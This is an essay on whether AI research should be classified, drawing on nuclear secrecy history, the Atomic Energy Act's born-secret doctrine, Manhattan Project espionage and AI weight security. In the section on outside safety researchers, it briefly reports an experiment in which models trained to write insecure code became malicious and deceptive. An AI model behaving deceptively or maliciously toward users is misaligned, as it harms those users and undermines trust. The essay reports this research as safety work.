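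Defenders had too little information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of warnings so mixed that even security experts struggled to judge the threat. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take down important systems. Once outsiders can plausibly guess the affected algorithm, withholding its name does less to hinder attackers and still leaves defenders unsure what to replace first.

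### Whether the physicists' conditions hold for AI

| What withholding relied on | Fission research in 1940 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories | A small number of university groups | Three American companies lead, with Chinese developers some months behind |
| Few places to publish | A handful of journals with cooperative editors | Anyone can post a paper or a model online |
| A shared enemy | Nazi Germany | None that American and Chinese developers have in common |
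| No holdout | Joliot-Curie had stopped publishing | Any capable developer can break an agreement |

Writing to editors, as Breit did, would not achieve much today. A result is best controlled inside the company that found it, which has contracts and access controls that universities in 1940 lacked. Information still leaks despite these controls. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* reports that vague social media posts from employees were among the clues that preceded the autumn's mathematical results.

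Cryptography is an easier case for withholding than most, because rival companies and countries depend on much of the same encryption, and few would want to publish an attack that exposed their own banks. But a foreign intelligence service that found the weakness could use it secretly, and an agreement among companies not to publish would not prevent that.

### Who checks a company's reasons

Secrecy about a dangerous result also protects the business of the company that found it. If published, the methods might help competitors get more out of their own models, and the dates might show how fast an unreleased model is improving or how long customers went without a warning. The joint statement gives a good security reason for silence, but outsiders cannot tell whether that reason applies to everything the companies left out.

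The government provides some check. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use, according to a Register article quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Their confirmation establishes that the problem is real, but not whether the companies and the government are withholding more than they need to. The NSA is a poor judge of that, because a code-breaking agency can benefit from a weakness that stays secret. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew. As he understands it, the experts who have seen the findings are sworn to secrecy, and he wants cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk.

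Anthropic had used a better check only days earlier. On 30 November it published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. It had first shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026). Outside cryptographers judged the work interesting but no threat to systems in use. The same kind of group could review results that a company withholds. The company would give the group a dated copy of the full finding, much as Joliot-Curie's group did with the Academy, so that the reviewers could later establish how long the company had waited before warning anyone. The reviewers would say publicly whether the secrecy was justified and set a date to reconsider it. They would need to have no financial interest in the company and be free to publish their verdict without its permission.

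### When rivals can find the same result

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others will too, although the joint statement does not say whether the two found the same ones. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Reuters, in Geo News, 2026) mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Ninety days after the joint statement is early March 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of that year, with critical systems earlier, and most organisations will be slower. If the estimate is even roughly right, secrecy will last for only part of the time the repair takes. Secrecy also does little to protect messages that spies have already recorded and can decrypt once they have the method.

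How long a company should keep a method secret depends on how fast defenders can replace what it breaks and how soon someone else is likely to find it. The company should publish once most important systems are safe, or once attackers clearly have the method, because secrecy then keeps it only from defenders.

Stopping research is a different decision from withholding its results. Reuters' sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI work on cryptography at the NSA's request. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes how the agency pushed back on such reports. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but nuclear history supports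 her on this point. Breit's committee kept sensitive papers moving among the researchers who needed them, and American work on reactors went ahead. A long pause would give up the early warning that made the December disclosure useful to defenders.

The graphite case is a poor guide for AI results that reveal a danger in common training methods. The Allies gained from Bothe's mistake because it held back a German bomb. But if a company learns that a common training method makes models deceive their users, a rival that doesn't know this may release a dangerous model, and the harm may spread beyond the rival's customers. The company should share such a finding quickly with its competitors, including foreign ones, even if it has to leave out details that would help someone build a more capable model.

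## Whether the law should classify AI research

Voluntary silence ends when one person with the result publishes it. In 1946, Congress replaced voluntary silence about nuclear weapons with a law that makes most of the important information secret, no matter who discovers it. AI may be moving in the same direction. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) says Reuters reported in early December 2026 that the NSA might require security clearances for AI work on cryptography and the right to see the findings first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the effort to "a secret regulatory regime".

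The NSA once tried to extend the born-secret idea to cryptography by voluntary agreement, without legislation, according to a 1982 work by the philosopher Sissela Bok that Quist cites. Only Congress could make such an arrangement a general rule.

### Compartmentalisation and what it cost

Compartmentalisation, the practice of giving workers only the information they need for their own tasks, began with civilian scientists. The National Defense Research Committee, which took over uranium research in June 1940, adopted it to persuade the Army and Navy that academics could keep secrets. Its secretary later wrote that the practice had probably gone too far but had made the armed services more willing to trust the committee. Groves then enforced it strictly throughout the Manhattan Project. He testified in 1954 that scientists who knew about the whole project would have gone "frittering from one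 thing to another" instead of doing their own jobs.

Compartmentalisation slowed the work in at least one case. The Navy had been developing thermal diffusion since before 1942, and Groves knew about its pilot plant by that December, but the Manhattan Project took no real interest in the process until June 1944. Szilard told the Senate that Oppenheimer recommended it only because at least two scientists had broken the rules to tell people about it. He also said that without compartments the United States would have realised in autumn 1940 that a bomb was practical, and would probably have had one before the invasion of Europe. That exaggerates a little, because the first test came four years after British scientists reached the same conclusion in mid-1941. Four years from autumn 1940 would be late 1944, a few months after the invasion.

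Compartments could also endanger workers. At Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, staff were going to handle solutions of enriched uranium, which can start a chain reaction if too much collects in one vessel. The chemist Harold Urey testified that they learned of this danger only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. A source at the plant told Quist decades later that the engineers had already allowed for it and their original equipment would have been safe. Even so, the visitor's unplanned check led them to add a larger safety margin.

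### How information becomes Restricted Data

The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Congress gave up the distinction because nobody could say where basic science ended and technical information began. News of Soviet spying in Canada also made legislators stricter. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, suggests that the legal category of Restricted Data might never have existed if Groves had not leaked that news while a committee was working on the bill.

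The final Act defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data the AEC decided it could safely publish. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that about three people probably wrote the clause.

| | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An executive order by the president | The Atomic Energy Act |
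| How it becomes secret | An official decides that it should be | It fits the definition |
| Private research | Exempt unless the government owns or controls it | Included |
| How it stops being secret | An official releases it, or a set period ends | Officials decide to release it; no period ends automatically |

Restricted Data is "born secret," meaning it is classified from the moment it is created, so a physicist who designs a bomb alone at home has created a secret. The physicist has broken no law, but may not show the design to anyone who lacks clearance and could even lose the right to keep it. Passing on such data with intent to harm the United States can mean life in prison. In practice, classification still involves an official, because Energy Department rules from 1998 require the secretary or deputy secretary to determine personally, in writing, that privately generated information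 is Restricted Data.

Officials have most of their discretion in declassification. The 1946 Act allowed the AEC to release data only if publication would not harm "the common defense and security". In 1954 Congress changed the test to "undue risk", which lets officials accept some danger for a benefit, and ordered a continuous review of what could be released. Congress wanted companies to build reactors, and the AEC soon began issuing permits that let businesses see useful secret data. Releasing data about the military use of weapons also requires the Defense Department's agreement, and the president settles disputes. The Energy and Defense Departments can together move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name, this data is still secret, but it is open to people with ordinary military clearances.

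### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

For three decades, people mostly did what the Atomic Energy Commission asked. In 1950, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s, four companies gave up private research on centrifuges at the commission's request.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland was a journalist with little training in physics who had interviewed scientists and read encyclopedias, and had never had access to Restricted Data. When the magazine refused to withhold the article, the government sued to stop publication. It conceded that much of his information was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it explained concepts that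 nobody had put together in public before. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March, reasoning that free speech would not survive a nuclear war.

The government's position then collapsed. By suing, it had suggested that Morland was right. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with details of hydrogen bomb design, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. A Justice Department lawyer admitted that "nobody could know" what was already public (quoted from Wellerstein's book in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023, *Roundtable Review 15-11*). In September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing essentially the same information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. *The Progressive* published the article that November.

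No court has invalidated the concept of Restricted Data, although one contributor to the roundtable writes that an appeals court did. The Supreme Court has never considered it. One judge was willing to stop an article about the most destructive weapon ever built, but the injunction achieved little over the following six months.

### Secret at adolescence

The government has also classified private inventions. On 26 June 2001, the energy secretary determined that some privately generated information about SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, was Restricted Data. This was the first use of the 1998 rule. *Secrecy News*, a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, at first called the case unique, but published a correction after officials told it about another laser enrichment process and about fusion technology that a company called KMS developed in the early 1970s.

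Research on new ways to separate isotopes is subject to a less strict rule than the rest of nuclear science. Anyone may work on them openly until a process shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of bomb material. Under a 1972 notice, researchers were to inform the AEC once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could tell them what to keep secret. Quist remarks that such information becomes classified at "adolescence" rather than at birth. This exception suits AI much better than born secrecy does, but people who propose born secrecy for AI rarely mention it.

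### What secrecy delayed and what it cost

Wellerstein worked on his history of nuclear secrecy for well over a decade and still says he doesn't know whether secrecy works. The best argument for it, he told D'Agostino, is that a country missing information may need more time and money, which gives diplomats longer to act. He thinks politics, expense, treaties and sabotage better explain which countries got the bomb than access to written secrets does.

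The history of the Soviet bomb supports his view. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Moscow detailed information, which Soviet scientists used mainly to check and coordinate their own work. Two of the reviewers in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues read the book as showing that espionage sped up the Soviet programme little, if at all. If seeing the design saved a capable state so little time, hiding it could not have delayed that state much.

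Countries with less expertise probably gained more from stolen secrets. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor, and Pakistan used them to build its bomb. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, though Libya never came close to a weapon. Quist reports that some of the information the US government declassified between 1955 and 1978 also helped foreign weapons programmes, more than the government had expected. In 1981 Congress let the Energy Department restrict some of that information again.

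The harms of classification build up through decisions that are each quite sensible. Wellerstein describes an official deciding whether to release one technical fact. Releasing it would probably improve somebody's research slightly, but at worst it could help a terrorist build a bomb. Waiting a few more years looks prudent, and the next official reasons the same way. These decisions produce a huge store of secrets, most of them dull. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same document, redacted by different censors, and combined them to recover the missing text, which covered details such as the size of a nozzle.

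In a 2021 essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Joshua Roebke puts the government's spending on classification at roughly $20 billion a year. That figure covers all secrets, not just nuclear ones. Officials review about 100 million pages a year for release, but agencies produce new secret pages faster.

Secrecy also held back research and public debate. Even Edward Teller, who wanted more powerful bombs, thought it slowed weapons development, according to Physics World. Most work on laser fusion stayed classified until Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released it in the 1990s, along with a full list of nuclear tests and the size of the plutonium stockpile. Wellerstein believes that secrecy helped the American arsenal grow so large, because few people outside government knew its size and many assumed the subject was off limits. A law that leaves openness up to officials will produce it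 only occasionally. O'Leary's releases could not be undone, but her successors behaved much like her predecessors, according to a FAS review of the book in *Secrecy News*.

### Whether a model can already hold nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, point out that the Act covers information no matter how it was produced. If a model explained how to build a nuclear bomb, its answer could be Restricted Data even if the model had pieced it together from public sources, as Morland did. The Act also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop someone about to violate it, which might include a company about to release a model.

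The "born secret" doctrine might apply differently to open and closed models. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter what users see, so perhaps only the answers it blocks would be secret. If the company publishes the weights, users can remove the filter. The weights themselves might then be secret from the point in training when the model learned the restricted information, and nobody could recall them.

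A conviction requires intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the data will be used to injure it. Zhang and Henderson note that Judge Warren largely assumed this requirement was met once he accepted that Morland's article was dangerous. AI companies have publicly warned that their models might help people make weapons, which would make it harder for them to claim they were unaware of the risk.

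Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" that a developer would be liable for such an answer, which seems too confident. Judge Warren's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned an article that editors had read and chosen to print. A developer that tests its model and blocks dangerous answers is trying to keep them from being published. The 1998 rule is another obstacle, because an energy secretary cannot personally review millions of chatbot answers. It would be much more practical to apply the law to a single set of weights awaiting publication.

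The Act also creates a legal risk for companies that test their models for dangerous capabilities. A tester who gets a model to produce a working bomb design may have created Restricted Data that the company has no right to hold, which is another reason to do such tests at the weapons laboratories. Large developers already have contacts there, but Zhang and Henderson want a published threshold and a clear procedure for smaller developers. They also warn that the Act may override state laws on nuclear information from AI.

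The Act covers only nuclear matters, so none of this helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Nuclear matters are also where a model's answer is least likely to be enough on its own to let someone do harm. Zhang and Henderson end by asking whether governments should worry less about information and more about what people do with it.

### Whether Congress could create a similar category for AI

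Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who work at organisations concerned with AI risk, examine in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) what a new law would need to survive in court. They expect judges to protect research ideas more strongly than model weights, because people write algorithms partly to explain methods to each other, while weights are numbers that instruct a machine. In a 1990s case about encryption software, judges treated code that people could read as speech, but the appeals court later withdrew its ruling, so the question is still open. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could stop a company from publishing a model more easily than it could stop a professor from publishing a paper.

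A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher apply the test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 the government could point to Hiroshima and to decades of hydrogen bomb tests. Mark and Scher doubt that a prediction about future AI, even one of human extinction, would be enough.

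The unpublished attacks on cryptography make a stronger case for classification than anything available in 2025, because an expert could demonstrate one to a judge. But Anthropic and OpenAI have said there is no immediate threat to the public, and a defence lawyer would quote them. A paper on cheaper training would be even harder to suppress, because any damage would depend on what somebody later built with it.

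The president could not create the category alone. Ordinary classification does not extend to research that the government neither owns nor controls, and the Defense Production Act is meant to secure supplies rather than restrict the spread of ideas. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has also required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already provides some of this authority by letting the government keep a private patent application secret, but a company can avoid it by not applying for a patent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the act among precedents worth studying.

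Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for such a statute. They also want Congress to exempt the new agency from much of the usual procedure, because approval to collect a new kind of information from companies can take more than 200 days. The delay is a real problem, but an agency that can silence researchers needs more supervision than one that licenses products, and public comment and outside review might also persuade a judge that the agency is not simply a censor.

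Born secrecy is a weaker precedent for classifying AI research than it looks. Mark and Scher suggest that it may have helped indirectly, since no terrorist group is known to have a nuclear weapon, but the difficulty of getting plutonium explains that at least as well. Information was also easier to control in 1946. Quist notes that the government then controlled the whole field, from uranium mines to finished weapons, so almost all the information originated in a secret programme. New ideas in AI come from companies and universities in many countries. Private research like this has come under the Atomic Energy Act only a few times, and the one publisher that fought the Act in court went on to publish.

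### When the secret is most of the product

Wellerstein contrasts a bomb design with a computer virus. Somebody still has to build the bomb from metal and explosives, whereas the virus's code is already the finished technology. Model weights are like the virus. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, names weights and research ideas as AI's core secrets. It argues that publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction is potentially worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists would get the weights too.

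Keeping weights secret is therefore more valuable than keeping a bomb design secret. It is also feasible, because the weights are large files in a few data centres and a company can limit who copies them. Protecting them requires security rules and perhaps limits on release, and a doctrine restricting what people may think or write would add very little.

Keeping a research idea secret could be very valuable. A training method that cut the necessary compute by two-thirds, for example, would let a rival with a third of the chips match an American developer. But an idea like that may fit on one page, and an engineer who changes jobs takes it along. Chinese developers are only months behind and may find it themselves. The law and its clearances would stay in place for decades to protect secrets that would often last only months.

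*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* acknowledges that companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, and adds that the security of these methods has probably had less attention than the security of weights. A born-secret law would back companies' secrecy with criminal penalties, but it would change daily work most for universities and developers of open models, who publish their methods. The Atomic Energy Act treats even foreign nuclear information as Restricted Data unless officials remove it from that category. The same wording in an AI law could have absurd results, such as making it a crime for an American student to explain a method from a Chinese paper.

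### What outside safety researchers would lose

Many safety findings also show how to cause the harm they warn about. Mark and Scher mention an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code sometimes became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Developers need to know this to avoid doing it by accident, but someone who wants a malicious model can use it too. Under a broad born-secret law, the researchers might have needed permission to warn anyone, and companies without clearance would have gone on making the mistake unless, as at Y-12, a chance visitor warned them.

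Clearances would also keep out many of the people best able to help. The government rarely gives them to foreigners, who make up a large part of the AI research workforce, and researchers who hold clearances may not be able to publish criticism. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that limits on finding weaknesses in encryption would leave Americans more exposed, and favours open research with responsible disclosure. His argument is less convincing for flaws like those announced in December, which defenders cannot fix quickly.

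The rules themselves can also become secret. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin 2026). The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data, by contrast, is public. If a definition is secret, researchers cannot obey it and Congress cannot tell whether officials are applying it too broadly.

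### A narrower law

Congress should follow the isotope rule for AI research rather than make the research born secret. Research would stay open until a researcher demonstrated a specific ability on a published list, such as a practical way to break widely used encryption. The researcher would then have to report it. An official would have a few weeks to decide, in writing, whether to restrict the method, and would have to defend the decision before a judge if the researcher objected. Warnings about how models fail would be exempt as long as they did not include working instructions for a weapon or an attack.

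Each restriction should end after a year unless the official renews it with fresh evidence. That would reverse the reasoning Wellerstein describes, because doing nothing would release the information. Congress could also revive the idea behind the AEC's access permits and let independent safety researchers see restricted methods after a limited background check. Even this law would probably not contain an idea that several companies had already found. It would be most useful when only one or two laboratories know a dangerous method, during the months it takes to repair whatever the method breaks.

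## How to guard against spies without silencing staff

A law can restrict a dangerous method only if the people who know it keep it secret. The Manhattan Project had tighter security than any earlier American research programme, yet historians have identified four people at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union. The same security system delayed scientists' objections to bombing Japan, and in 1954 officials revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance to shut him out of government.

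### Screening, surveillance and remote sites

From June 1940 everyone on the civilian uranium programme needed a security clearance, and the Army tightened security much further after 1942. Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford were remote sites surrounded by barbed wire, with military police at the checkpoints day and night, according to the Nuclear Museum. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes security agents posing as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers. Others worked undercover in the laboratories. The leading scientists had bodyguards, and one security officer proposed that Oppenheimer's also monitor him.

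The agents mostly found careless talk. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* draws on the project's official history, which lists over 1,500 leak cases but only about 100 cases of suspected espionage. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South alarmed investigators by preaching about the energy in uranium-235, a topic they had taken from a Bible college's pamphlet.

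Officials often set vetting concerns aside when they needed someone's talent. Oppenheimer's brother, wife and sister-in-law had been communists, and a security officer reported in June 1943 that he might still be connected with the Communist Party himself. Groves ordered his clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". After the war, the Atomic Energy Act required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who was to see Restricted Data. The resulting permission became known as a Q clearance.

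Surveillance stopped some spies. Counterintelligence agents found people passing information from the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories. The laboratories dismissed them, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless jobs. But *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that opening mail and tapping telephones at Los Alamos caught nobody.

### How the secrets left Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, offered to help Soviet intelligence in 1941 while working on the British bomb programme. He reached Los Alamos in August 1944 with a British team whose members Groves had accepted on British assurances. In June 1945 he met his courier, Harry Gold, at a bridge in Santa Fe and handed over a description of the plutonium bomb.

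Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, contacted Soviet intelligence while on leave in New York in autumn 1944. A friend carried messages for him. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who worked on the moulds for the bomb's explosives, sent information through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Hall and Greenglass did not know about each other's spying, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, a Department of Energy history. Most of the project's spies volunteered out of belief rather than for money, so a check for debts or a criminal record would have missed them.

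American codebreakers exposed Fuchs after the war by reading Soviet cables. He confessed in January 1950, which led the FBI to Gold and then to Greenglass. Hall had used a different courier, and the government did not want to reveal the codebreaking in court, so it never charged him.

Compartmentalisation limited what some spies could steal. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) examines the fourth Los Alamos spy, an Army technician whom historians identified only in 2019. Seborer worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators and probably saw little beyond them. Fuchs did far more damage than the other spies. He was a senior theorist who attended meetings across the laboratory, and he had earlier helped design the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. An AI company can likewise keep most of its staff away from its main methods, but not the senior researchers who combine those methods into a new model.

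### How much time the spies saved

The bomb the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 was almost a copy of the one the Americans had tested four years earlier. The similarity proves that Soviet scientists used the stolen design, but not that they would have taken much longer without it.

OSTI estimates that spying saved the Soviet bomb project at least 12 to 18 months. The Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports the historian David Holloway's view that it saved months or even years. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a common estimate of one to two years and notes that Richard Rhodes's figure of two years rests mainly on Moscow learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Wellerstein thinks the saving is hard to measure because Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves. He adds that producing the bomb material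 was most of the job, and that they had to work out most of it on their own.

Two years' early notice probably saved the Soviet programme less than two years. In 1943 it had about 20 scientists, so it could not do much with the news, and it was short of uranium. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, thought that uranium taken from Germany brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. Even with an early design, the programme could not build the bomb until it had plutonium.

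Stolen ideas can also mislead the thief. Fuchs gave Moscow early American work on a hydrogen bomb design that was flawed. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Soviet scientists unsuccessfully pursued a version of that design until early 1954. Somebody who steals an AI company's unfinished research may likewise spend months on an approach the company later abandons.

### Why safety work cannot wait for a final lead

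Ord argues that no AI developer should count on having a long enough lead to stop and do safety research. Even with security as strict as that of Los Alamos, he expects key ideas to reach rivals between two months and two years after the breakthrough. Developers therefore have to work on safety while they build more powerful AI, rather than waiting until just before it reaches general intelligence, as some people propose.

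The table compares Ord's dates for what reached Moscow with the dates of the work itself.

| Information | Allied scientists had it | Moscow had it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the British report on a uranium bomb | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
| Reactors can make plutonium for a bomb | Early 1941 | March 1943 | About 2 years |
| Implosion might be useful | Spring 1943 | March 1945 | About 2 years |
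| Detailed design of the implosion bomb | Tested July 1945 | October 1945 | 3 months after the test |

Ord is too quick to conclude that leaked ideas leave rivals "only just behind". The Soviet Union had the detailed design of the bomb by October 1945 and still needed almost four years to test one. A rival that steals an AI model's weights can use them almost immediately, but one that steals a training method still has to train its own model, which takes months and a great deal of computing power.

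Ord also recognises that Soviet spying had unusual advantages, since the Soviet Union was an ally at the time and many educated people in Britain and America sympathised with communism. He guesses that spying will stay effective anyway, perhaps because some people now believe in open technology as strongly as others once believed in communism. His advice holds even if he is wrong, because Chinese developers are only months behind without needing a spy like Fuchs. A company with a six-month lead that needs a year of safety work should not plan to do it all at the end.

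### How much security AI companies can buy cheaply

Leopold Aschenbrenner agrees that spying is effective but thinks the United States can still protect a lead. In *Situational Awareness* he complained that in 2024 thousands of people at AI companies had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Some discussed these secrets at parties, and outsiders could look through the office windows. When security is that poor, basic measures should help a lot. He points to trading firms, whose staff mostly keep profitable strategies secret even though they could give one away in an hour's conversation.

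The comparison with trading firms is a little generous to AI companies. Trading firms often pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, whereas California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a 10% slowdown is worth accepting, because keeping an advantage while working at 90% speed is better than having all of it stolen. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much leaks. Suppose a rival gets half of a company's advances. A measure that slows research by 10% would then increase the company's advantage if it cut the leaked share below about 44%. If only a tenth were leaking, the measure would have to stop every leak just to break even. Strict security therefore helps most at companies whose security is weakest. A company may still refuse to slow down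 if its competitors don't, which is a reason for the government to set the same minimum for all of them.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, by the consultancy Gladstone AI, makes similar complaints based on more than 100 interviews. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights unnoticed, and said managers left the flaws unfixed for months. Other insiders said that state-backed hackers regularly stole leading models. These claims merit investigation but are not proven, because the interviewees are anonymous, some passages are blacked out, and Gladstone favours deeper government involvement. Theft can also involve simple methods. The 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, alleges that he copied trade secrets into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded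 them to a personal account.

Companies have tightened security since Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 on its own security scale, on which only level 4 offers a chance against the most capable states. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its strongest model, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Its standard was meant to stop criminal groups. It did not cover employees with lasting access to the weights or state attackers who specifically targeted the company, and Fuchs would have fit both exclusions. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted sensitive projects to small groups of staff and added fingerprint checks. Neither account is an independent test of whether the protections work.

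Stopping a determined state requires much more. Aschenbrenner wants data centres with no outside connection, secure rooms for all research staff and constant monitoring, and thinks only the government could provide this. *America's Superintelligence Project* adds new sites far from cities, where eavesdropping is harder, and searches of employees' own phones. Some easier measures would help without watching people so closely, and they are worth taking now. The NSA could attack the companies' systems to find holes, and a company could require two people to approve any copying of weights. The remote sites and phone searches would bring back the harms of Los Alamos, some of which fell on people who were not spies.

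### Two warnings that went through channels

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report urging the government to show the bomb to the world on a desert or barren island before using it on Japan. They warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. Because the project was secret, they could send the report only to officials who already knew about the project. Franck took the report to Washington, where an assistant to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, received it. The laboratory's head, Arthur Compton, attached a note objecting that the scientists had ignored the lives that using the bomb might save. A few days later a panel that included Compton and Oppenheimer advised that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Stimson may never have read the report.

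Szilard, who had signed it, then petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed the version dated 17 July. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. The petition reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still in Europe, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. When Szilard wanted to publish it after the war, the Army classified it, although it contained no technical secrets.

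Neither document would have been likely to change the decision, which had strong support among Truman's advisers. But the scientists' objections passed through the people running the programme they objected to, and Groves had no reason to hurry. He had distrusted Szilard for years. In 1942 he drafted a letter asking for Szilard to be interned as an enemy alien. Stimson refused to sign it, and Groves then had agents follow Szilard. They found no spying, and meanwhile nobody noticed that Fuchs was a spy.

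An AI company or agency could avoid this by letting staff raise safety objections without going through their managers. A regulator and the relevant committees of Congress could each name a cleared official who must receive any such objection unopened, record the date and reply within a fixed time. The State Department has had a similar arrangement for diplomats since 1971, which makes their objections harder to ignore, though nobody is obliged to agree with them.

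### How Oppenheimer lost his clearance

By 1953 Oppenheimer had made powerful enemies, partly by opposing a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb when he chaired the AEC's advisers. That December the AEC suspended his clearance. Nichols, now its general manager, wrote the charges, which included Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb as well as his old communist connections. The FBI tapped his lawyer's telephone during the case. A three-member board agreed that he was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners also voted against restoring it, by four to one, on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

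In 1954 the commissioners based their decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, terms taken from the 1946 Act. Oppenheimer had admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about a friend, Haakon Chevalier, who had approached him about passing information to the Soviet Union. Groves had known most of this during the war and kept him on. The main change between 1943 and 1954 was that officials wanted his advice less.

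Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision on 16 December 2022. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) attributes the decision to a "flawed process" that broke the AEC's own rules. Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, agrees that the case was a political attack but notes that the order does not say Oppenheimer deserved a clearance. He thinks the AEC would probably have revoked his clearance even under fair procedures, because lying to security officers is hard to excuse.

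He is probably right, and that makes the case more worrying as a precedent. Officials had a good security reason for more than a decade, and they acted on it when they had a political reason too. Few people who have worked for years among colleagues with varied pasts could be sure nobody would find something similar about them. An official can also end a clearance without proving a crime, and the accused may not see all the evidence because some of it is secret. People who lose their clearance no longer know the latest facts, so their later advice is easy to dismiss. Others learn to keep quiet, as when a student at MIT tried to organise a protest for Oppenheimer in 1954 and his professors told him to keep his head down.

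The law has improved only partly. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have since been reluctant to review decisions to deny or revoke clearances. In 2014 Congress made it illegal to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, but employees appeal mainly within the executive branch. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. A similar order could stop an AI company from operating if all its staff needed clearances.

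### What clearances would do to foreign-born researchers

*America's Superintelligence Project* cites a senior researcher who said that well over half of the researchers at one leading American AI company were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. The paper says Chinese intelligence pressures people, including some American citizens of Chinese descent, through relatives in China. It calls for much more thorough vetting, with questions about family and travel, but also for a way to clear foreign talent.

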